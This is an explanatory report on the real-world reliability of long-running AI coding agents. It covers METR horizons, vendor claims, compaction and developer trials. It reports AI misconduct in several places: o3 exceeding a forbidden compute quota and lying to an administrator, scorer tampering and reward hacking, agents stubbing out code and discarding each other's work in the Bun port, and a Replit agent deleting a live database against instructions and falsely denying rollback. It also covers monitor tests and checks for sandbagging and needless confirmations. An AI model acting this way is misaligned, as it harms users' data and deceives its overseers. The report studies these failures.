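METR had a model review GPT-5's reasoning and found that GPT-5 still cheated many times (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not shortening its measured horizon by underperforming on purpose.

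In a test by Apollo, which OpenAI also summarises, o3 had an urgent training job and 100 compute credits, too few to finish the job. It had been told not to change the quota, but it raised it to 500. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, o3 falsely replied that it had stayed within the original limit and invented another reason for the experiment's success.

Apollo's instructions had pushed the model strongly towards its goal, so the case does not show how often o3 would do this in ordinary work. Apollo thought o3 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by such scheming, but warned of smaller harms, such as a model misleading a user about its own mistake and leaving faulty code behind.

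### Whether longer runs make it worse

Transluce's cases arose in ordinary conversations, some presumably only a few messages long. A model can fabricate without a full context window or hours of accumulated errors, and OpenAI could provoke fabrication just by disabling a tool. But a longer run gives an agent more chances to make a false report, and more later work depends on each report.

The first effect is that a small rate of deception adds up over a long run. Suppose an agent writes 50 progress reports, and each independently has a 2.1% chance of being deceptive, the rate OpenAI's monitor found for GPT-5 in conversations. The chance of at least one deceptive report is then 1 − 0.979^50, or about 65%. At o3's rate of 4.8%, it is about 91%. These figures are only illustrative, because the rates come from chat responses rather than progress reports, and real cases probably cluster on impossible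 tasks.

It is less clear whether the rate itself rises as a run goes on. One of the obstacles in OpenAI's coding test was a job too large for the model to finish, so a model can falsely claim to have finished when a job is too big. But OpenAI broke its results down by the kind of obstacle, not by how far into a run the agent met it.

In METR's tests, o3 tampered with the scorer in 21% of runs of the kernel problem, which counts as an eight-hour task, but in about 1% of attempts overall. Opportunity seems to explain this difference better than task length does, since the agent could reach and change the scoring function in the kernel problem but presumably could not in many of the shorter tasks.

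An early false report can do damage long after the agent writes it. Suppose that an agent has to move an online shop to a new payment system, a job of 300 steps:

1. At step 20 it writes that the refund tests pass. It has not run them, and one would have failed.
2. At step 150 the scaffold compacts the history into a summary. The summary keeps the sentence about the tests, because it looks like a finished item, and drops the list of tool calls, which was the only sign in the context that the tests had never run.
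3. At step 220 a trial refund fails. The agent trusts its summary and looks for the cause in the code it has changed since step 20, where there is nothing to find.
4. At step 300 it runs out of budget, or reports that everything works except for an unexplained fault in the new system.

In a conversation, the user might have asked to see the test results right after step 20. Nobody reads an unattended run as it happens, so the false belief can persist in the agent's notes, as Gemini's search for a cup of tea did in Pokémon. The final failure may look like poor planning or a loop, so a reader who labels only the end of the transcript could miss its cause.

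This kind of error is easier to prevent than a bad plan, because the scaffold records which commands have run. A program could reject a claim that the tests pass unless the log contains a test run since the last edit. This check would catch invented test runs, but not real ones that the agent had rigged or misread.

### Newer models

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it checked for the deceptive behaviours it had first described for GPT-5. It also checked for two it had found in GPT-5.1, asking the user for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Unnecessary confirmations matter for long runs because an agent that asks for one overnight does nothing until someone answers in the morning.

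In April 2026 OpenAI also added monitoring tests to the system cards for two older models, o3 and GPT-5. The tests cover 24 environments and measure how well a second model can spot misbehaviour by reading transcripts. The score depends on both the misbehaviour the monitor catches and the innocent runs it correctly leaves alone, so a monitor that flagged every run would do badly.

Monitors that could read a model's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. They generally did better still when the reasoning was longer, and OpenAI found GPT-5 easier to monitor than o3 on average. Both models were bad at following OpenAI's instructions to write their reasoning in particular ways. For long stretches of reasoning, o3's success rate was close to 1%, so it is less likely that o3 could disguise its reasoning on request. These results are encouraging for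 OpenAI, which can read all of the reasoning, but outside developers mostly have to judge an agent by its actions and final report, much as the weaker monitors did.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the model checks its work and continues until the job is done. If that is accurate, the model has overcome the most common failure in METR's sample of o1 runs. But this is OpenAI's description of its own product. A fair test would repeat Kwa and colleagues' analysis on a sample of GPT-5.5's failed runs, with readers from outside the company.

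## Developers' reports of runs lasting seven hours or more

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each launched two models that the company said could code for seven hours or more. None of the four launch announcements gave the number of attempts behind the claim or the share that failed.

| Model | Announced | Longest run | What the agent built | Who observed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 7 hours | A feature for an open-source library | An engineer at Rakuten |
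| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | more than 7 hours | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | more than 30 hours | A workplace chat app | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | more than 24 hours | Not disclosed | OpenAI |

### Seven hours at Rakuten

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it wrote that the Japanese internet company Rakuten had tried the model on "a demanding open-source refactor" that ran independently for seven hours. (A refactor reorganises code without changing what it does.) Anthropic also supplied the example to Fortune (2025), which quoted a Rakuten manager as saying "nearly seven hours".

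A later customer story, Anthropic's *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code*, gives more detail. Kenta Naruse, a machine-learning engineer, asked Claude Code to give vLLM, a large open-source library, a way to extract activation vectors. These are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. The task sounds more like a new feature than a refactor. Claude Code finished it in a single run. Naruse wrote no code but gave "occasional guidance", so the run was not entirely unattended. Anthropic doesn't say how often he stepped in.

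The new code's output matched a reference method with 99.9% numerical accuracy, which is good evidence that the feature worked. Anthropic's list of key results describes this as "99.9% accuracy on complex code modifications". That reads like a success rate over many edits, but the page's only evidence for it is this one job.

In a 2026 Anthropic interview, *Working at the frontier*, Rakuten's general manager of AI for business, Yusuke Kaji, recalled that agents using older models would lose a lot of time correcting their path, or never finish, if they started in the wrong direction. According to Anthropic, one early mistake could waste a run of five hours or a full day unless a person checked in. Anthropic was promoting a newer model, Claude Fable 5, so it had a reason to stress its predecessors' faults. Still, Kaji's account fits the evidence that bad plans ruin more long tasks than small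 mistakes do.

### Runs inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that the company had seen GPT-5-Codex work for more than seven hours at a time on large tasks, fix failed tests and eventually deliver a working result. It doesn't name any of these tasks. OpenAI also tested the model on related work, a set of refactors from large, established projects, one of which changes 232 files to pass a single variable through the program. The model succeeded on 51.3% of them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5-Codex model to automate time-consuming coding tasks* (2025). It therefore failed nearly half the time at a kind of job OpenAI was recommending it for, although OpenAI didn't say how long these refactors took.

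Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* claimed more than 30 hours of focus on "complex, multi-step tasks". Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, noted that the claim lacked specifics. Anthropic told reporters a little more. Field (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, wrote that the model built a chat app similar to Slack, with about 11,000 lines of code, and stopped only when it had finished. Fortune (2025) mentioned "minimal oversight", which may mean that someone stepped in occasionally. Sean Ward, a customer and the head of iGent AI, also claimed runs of 30 hours or more (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours*).

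Eleven thousand lines in 30 hours is about six lines a minute. If a line averages 10 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second, it could output the finished app in under 40 minutes. Most of the run must have gone to other work, such as reasoning, testing and rewriting. Without the transcript, an outsider can't tell how much that work improved the app.

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) claims that the model worked for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI shared no details of the tasks. OpenAI published a shortened, sped-up video of the model refactoring Codex's own code, but did not say that this was the 24-hour run.

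OpenAI wrote that the long runs succeeded but did not say how it had checked. A run can appear successful when the model has cheated. METR used a monitor to look for cheating in 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed that 14 of those were reward hacks.

### What kept the agents working

OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex on real engineering work, such as building whole projects, debugging, large refactors and code review. Half of the failed o1 runs in METR's sample ended because the model gave up early. Training on complete projects probably makes giving up early less likely, since a half-finished project doesn't work.

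Tests matter because an agent can use the results to decide what to do next. OpenAI describes the model repeatedly fixing test failures in both of its long runs. A thorough set of tests can give a coding agent hours of useful feedback, whereas the airline database in τ-bench accepts a forbidden refund without returning an error. In Anthropic's announcement of Sonnet 4.5, a customer says the model's skill at testing its own code lets Devin, a coding agent, run longer.

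GPT-5-Codex also adjusts its effort to the task. OpenAI ranked its employees' requests by the number of tokens the model generated. In the lowest tenth, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the highest tenth, it spent twice as long as GPT-5 reasoning, editing and testing. A seven-hour run is therefore partly a result of training the model to persist on hard jobs, which doesn't by itself make it more skilled.

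Agents on long runs also need somewhere to keep information. When developers gave Opus 4 access to files, it could save important facts in them, and it wrote itself a navigation guide while playing Pokémon. With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added a memory tool and a way to edit an agent's context, both meant to allow longer runs. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to compact its context.

### Compaction and what it can lose

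When a session nears the limit of the context window, Codex automatically compacts the session's history, and the model continues in a new window that begins with the shortened version. This repeats until the task is finished. OpenAI says a single task can run to millions of tokens this way.

Earlier versions of Codex could already compact a session's history, but OpenAI calls GPT-5.1-Codex-Max its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows. OpenAI doesn't describe the training. Presumably the model was trained on jobs too long for one window, so its reward depended partly on whether the shortened history kept the information the model needed.

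Take the refactor that changes 232 files. When the first window fills up, the agent has edited 90 of them. It has skipped three because another program generates them and would overwrite any edit. It has also tried a shortcut that broke the database tests, and the user has told it not to rename any public function. If the summary reads "90 of 232 files done, continue with the rest", the agent has lost several details:

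| Lost detail | What the agent may do | How the mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Which 90 files it has finished | Miss a file | The program doesn't compile |
| That the shortcut failed | Try it again | The database tests fail again |
| Why it skipped three files | Edit them | The edits disappear the next time the other program runs |
| The rule about public functions | Rename one and update every use of it in the project | Someone else's program stops working |

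Forgetting the finished files or the failed shortcut mainly wastes time. Forgetting the rule is worse, because the agent can break it and still pass every test in the project.

The risk of losing a detail grows with the number of compactions. If a window holds 200,000 tokens and each summary takes 10,000, a run that produces two million tokens of history needs ten compactions. If, hypothetically, a detail had a 95% chance of surviving each one, it would have a 60% chance of surviving all ten (0.95^10). At 99%, the chance would be 90%. In practice, a detail that has survived once is probably more likely to survive again, and a rule in a file that the agent can reread doesn't depend on the summary.

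OpenAI did not report how much information its compaction summaries lose. It ran all its launch benchmarks with compaction on, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex. The difference is weak evidence of compaction's effect, because the newer model also ran at a higher reasoning setting and most single bug fixes presumably fit into one context window.

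### How a seven-hour run fits a two-hour horizon

METR's estimates of GPT-5's 50% time horizon range from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. A seven-hour run by GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI built from GPT-5, doesn't contradict these estimates, because the seven hours are how long the agent worked, while the horizon is based on how long a person would need. OpenAI didn't say how long the same work would have taken a person. It could be well over seven hours, because agents usually work faster than people, or well under, if the agent spent much of the run waiting for tests or redoing its own work.

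Horizons are also calculated from failed runs as well as successful ones, whereas a company can choose which run to announce. On METR's original curve, GPT-5 succeeds at about 26% of tasks that take a person eight hours. If a company gave it ten unrelated tasks of that length, there would be a 95% chance (1 − 0.74^10) of at least one success to announce, even though the model would typically fail seven or eight of them.

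The gap between reported run length and measured time horizon is wider for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI had seen it work for more than 24 hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes, only slightly above GPT-5's 26 minutes.

Those estimates come from METR's own scaffold. The estimate of less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold is surprising, since OpenAI recommends the model only for Codex and similar programs. METR calls that result preliminary and suspects that Codex suits somewhat different work from METR's test tasks, so the low figure is weak evidence about how well Codex serves ordinary programmers. But the result does suggest that a scaffold that can keep a model running for a day doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to succeed.

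### How long ordinary turns last

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works in everyday use. It does this by timing turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile is the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds.

| Run | Length | Multiple of the median |
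|---|---|---|
| Median turn | about 45 seconds | 1 |
| 99.9th percentile, September 2025 | under 25 minutes | about 33 |
| 99.9th percentile, January 2026 | over 45 minutes | about 60 |
| Opus 4 at Rakuten | 7 hours | 560 |
| Sonnet 4.5's longest claim | over 30 hours | 2,400 |

The median hardly changed over these months, so nearly all the growth was among the longest turns. This growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that it came both from better models and from users learning to trust the tool with more ambitious work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks.

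Turns often end for reasons unrelated to the model's limits. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users let Claude act without approval more often than beginners did, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

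Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more independence than users give them. Part of its evidence comes from its own staff, whose success rate with Claude Code on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic used Claude to judge which sessions had succeeded, and it sells the product, so outside confirmation would be useful. The turn lengths come only from interactive Claude Code sessions, so they probably exclude many of the longest runs. Even so, runs of seven hours were evidently very rare in normal use.

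### Eleven days with 64 agents

A project from May 2026 is much better documented than any of the 2025 claims. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this is not an independent report, but he writes openly about what went wrong.

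No single agent worked for 11 days. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, up to four at a time with 16 copies of Claude in each. A workflow here is a loop that hands out small jobs. The port went through these stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A workflow then listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
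2. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.
3. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewers could not see the first copy's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong.
4. The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among 64 copies.
5. Further workflows ran Bun's existing tests, which work with either language. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and by 14 May every test passed on all six platforms.

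The guides and error lists served much the same purpose as a summary in a single long run. They kept the state of the project outside any one context window, so an agent needed only the rules and its own small piece of the work. A reviewer, the compiler or a test could catch an agent's mistakes.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output and changing the loops. Two minutes into the full translation, copies of Claude began running commands that shelved or discarded one another's unfinished changes, and he had to ban those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled without doing the work, much like reward hacking. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

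The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The models wrote 690 million tokens and read nearly 78 billion, about 113 for every token they wrote. Agents reread their history at every step, and 92% of the tokens they read came from the cache, which Anthropic charges less for.

Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) checked his own copy and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that the port broke, and says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line of Zig checked a result and, as part of the check, added a file to the list that Bun uses for live reloading. The equivalent Rust check is left out of the version that users receive, so the file was no longer added. Live reloading then failed in some projects,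 though it still worked in the developers' test version. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, had all passed.

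## Trials, code review and accidents on real work

Tests can miss bugs, as Bun's did, and they rarely check other qualities people need in software, such as whether colleagues can read and maintain the code. METR has therefore also studied agents on tasks from its own staff and from established open-source projects, and compared test results with human reviewers' verdicts.

### Issues from METR's own code

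Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's internal codebases. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, which made six tasks. Agents attempted each task at least five times. The maintainers, the people who look after the code, then graded the attempts as they would review a colleague's work:

- 1 if they could merge the change into the project as it stood
- 0.75 if it had trivial flaws but they could still merge it
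- 0.25 if it needed minor changes first
- 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first job | 235 min | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
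| Issue 10 | 20 min | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

o1 made six attempts at issue 1. An average of 0.875 means that the maintainers could have merged at least five of them. In that issue, a program for drawing plots had crashed, and the description included the full error message with the path of the missing file. The description of issue 8 was a single sentence, which noted that a resampling step did not reweight runs. A maintainer knew what that meant and fixed it in 20 minutes. The contractor spent nearly two hours on it and scored 0.25.

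These results make it less clear what a "one-hour task" is. Three of the jobs took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor more than an hour. Going by the maintainers' times, o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, should have completed most of the five-minute jobs, but it never completed issue 11. All four timed jobs took the contractors longer than o1's horizon, so its average score of 0.43 on them is unsurprising. The contractors' times therefore predict the models' overall performance better. They don't explain why o1 nearly always completed an 81-minute job and never a 93-minute one, but four jobs are too few to expect much precision.

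An hour on METR's scale is thus an hour of a skilled newcomer's work. If maintainers were always 5 to 18 times faster, GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes would correspond to 8 to 27 minutes of a maintainer's time. These figures are probably too low, because METR designed its benchmark tasks to need little background knowledge, which reduces an insider's advantage. Newcomers still lose time on these tasks, though. METR watched 50 recordings of its baseliners and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

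Whether an agent saves a maintainer time also depends on how long its work takes to review. METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to grade an attempt. If a maintainer reviews one attempt and does the job herself when it fails, the agent must succeed on more than 70% of attempts to save her time on a five-minute job. At 70%, reviewing and redoing failed work would take an average of 3.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5 minutes. For a 20-minute job, the threshold is about 18%. Easy jobs were generally quicker to review, so the 70% threshold is probably somewhat lower in practice.

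### Messier tasks

Real jobs can also be harder than benchmark tasks of the same length because they are less tidy. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that they expected to make real work harder for agents, such as a novel situation, a need to coordinate with others in real time, or a limited resource that the agent can't replace. Three raters checked METR's longer tasks for these properties, and each task got one point per property.

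The average messiness score was 3.2 points, and no task scored more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length alone would predict. An agent that succeeded on half of the tasks of a certain length and average messiness would succeed on only about a quarter of equally long tasks that were three points messier.

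Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half of METR's suite. This gives some reassurance about METR's trend, but the messiest real work is messier than anything METR tested. The size of the penalty for messiness is also uncertain. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on properties they thought would trouble the models of the time, so the score may overstate how much messiness in general matters.

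### A randomized trial with experienced developers

Before August 2025, most people who used AI on real code treated it as an assistant and supervised it closely. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of this kind of use, which METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. On average, they had five years of experience with their project, which had over a million lines of code.

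The trial went as follows:

1. Each developer listed real issues that they wanted to resolve, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided, for each issue, whether the developer could use AI.
3. If AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
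4. They recorded their screens as they worked, submitted the change for the project's usual review, and reported how much time they had spent before and after it.

METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours on average. The measure of the effect is

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A value of −50% would mean AI halved the time. The raw figure was +34%, but by chance the issues in the AI group were slightly harder, according to the developers' estimates. After correcting for that, Becker and colleagues found that allowing AI made the work take 19% longer (95% interval: 2% to 39%).

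The result was unexpected. Becker and colleagues also collected predictions from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and asked the developers for their impressions at the end. The table converts these answers into the time a developer with AI would need for a job that takes 100 minutes without it.

| Source | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 minutes |
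| Developers' prediction | 76 minutes |
| Developers' impression afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

After many hours of using AI, the developers still believed it had made them faster. This is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time an agent saved them, including estimates from companies' customers.

The recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI allowed, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the model, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They lost more time on the issues they knew best. As with METR's own code, much of what the maintainers knew was not written down where the model could read it.

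One objection is that the developers had little experience with the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. A participant from Google's Chrome team wrote on domenic.me that company policy ruled out most outside AI coding tools at work, leaving only weekend projects for practice. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among the developers who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. However, the groups are too small to show whether inexperience explains the slowdown.

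The trial is weak evidence of how long an agent can work alone, because a developer supervised throughout. It does show that an assistant can complete many parts of a job and still slow its user down, if the user has to check and repair the output. Becker and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to new projects or to codebases the developer doesn't know, where AI could well speed up the work.

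### The follow-up

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Fifty-seven developers, ten of them from the original trial, took part and supplied over 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

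The newer tools appear to have saved time, but METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

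If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a trial can miss a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 37.5% of the total time. If the developer submits only the five tasks where AI doesn't help, the trial measures no saving. One participant described avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

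Agents that run for longer also make developers' time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while one or more agents ran, and couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken them. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it treats the trial as very weak evidence of how much.

### Passing the tests and merging the code

METR tried to find out why models that scored well on coding benchmarks had slowed down experienced developers in a trial. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no human help, on 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent could not see the tests they had written for their own solutions.

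One issue was a request for a function that cuts a string between visible characters, so that an emoji with a skin tone counts as one character. One test gives the function a string of three emoji, a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, and passes if the function returns the pizza. A test like this can show that the function works, but not that the project's users will understand its documentation.

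The agent's solutions passed all the tests in 38% of runs, close to what METR's horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would predict. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and one didn't implement the core function correctly.

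The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original job had taken. The agent had done useful work, but someone who relied on the tests would have counted these runs as complete successes.

None of the 15 solutions was acceptable, but with such a small sample the true share of acceptable solutions could still be as high as about 20%. The reviewers also worked at METR rather than on the projects, and both projects have very high standards. A larger study has since addressed several of these problems.

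In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that four active maintainers had reviewed 296 patches written by GPT-5 and four Claude models for bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 95 issues in three projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions depend on the reviewer. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 0.34/0.68 = 50%.

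Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when graded by the benchmark. Subtracting that from GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified gives about 51%. The gap for GPT-5 may be larger, because METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

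Maintainers rejected some code for its style, but they rejected other code because it did not fix the bug or broke something else. Claude improved mostly in code quality from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. METR found weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. That result disappeared when METR included only the models that had led the benchmark when they were released.

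The human-written patches for these issues changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 for the issues in METR's earlier review. This may be one reason maintainers would have merged about half of the passing patches here, whereas none of the four in the earlier review was ready, since a longer change has more places where it can break a project's rules. But the earlier review also required tests and documentation, and it tested only one model, which was older than most of those in the later review.

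METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. But the study undermines the assumption that work is finished once it passes its tests, and METR's own time horizons largely depend on that assumption.

### The Replit database

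In July 2025 an agent with access to a live system did more serious damage than a rejected patch, which wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes programs from users' descriptions. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he spent about 100 hours on it and posted about it as he went.

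Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the eighth day, before the accident, Lemkin was already complaining of unrequested changes, overwritten code and made-up data. In a report in the AI Incident Database, he says the agent made one change after he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to.

On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. He had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change a running system, and his instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run database commands without permission.

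The agent also made false statements:

- It told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version of a project, would not work in this case. As Fortune (2025) reports, he was able to recover the data anyway. The Stack quotes a description of the function according to which it covers database changes too.
- It had produced fabricated test results and fake data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page.

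The false statement about rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had accepted it, he might have given up on data he could still restore. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claims instead of relying on them.

The agent's explanation deserves the same caution. It wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries returned nothing. Empty results may well have triggered the commands, but the agent may also have invented the explanation, as o3 did with accounts of its own work in Transluce's conversations.

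Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began to separate each project's development database from its live one automatically, so that an agent working on the code could no longer reach the live records. It also promised better rollback and a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SFist (2025) reports that Masad offered Lemkin a refund.

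Separating the databases is probably the most important of these changes. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and he complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce it. An agent may overlook or misinterpret an instruction, especially in a long project, but it can't delete a database that its account has no permission to change.

The case adds little to the evidence on how long a particular model can work, because the news reports don't name the language model behind Replit's agent and Lemkin was talking to the agent throughout the project. But it does show a risk that METR's tasks mostly leave out. Very few of those tasks penalize a single mistake, so an agent can usually try again. On a live system, one command can ruin days of otherwise good work.

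No one can calculate a failure rate from this accident either, because that would require the number of comparable sessions on Replit, which could be in the thousands or the millions, and the number of similar accidents that nobody reported. Lemkin's own hours are too few to give a precise rate, since one deletion in 100 hours would be compatible with a true rate of anything from one every 18 hours to one every 4,000. Even that range assumes that someone had chosen his project for study before the accident, when it became famous because of the accident.

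### How much help agents needed in 2026

More recent agents can take on larger jobs, but people still have to correct or reject much of their work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting studies. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

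Two case studies can't establish how often agents fail at research, and authors who have already answered a question may judge another answer unusually strictly. Still, the result is consistent with METR's code reviews: in both, the agents could produce work that ran, but experts in the subject didn't consider it good enough.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the company's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention.

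That share covers only successful tasks. If the agents had succeeded on 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. An intervention doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was failing, since users of Claude Code often interrupted just to supply missing context. But METR's agents get no such help, so a task that OpenAI counts as a success might have been a failure in METR's tests.
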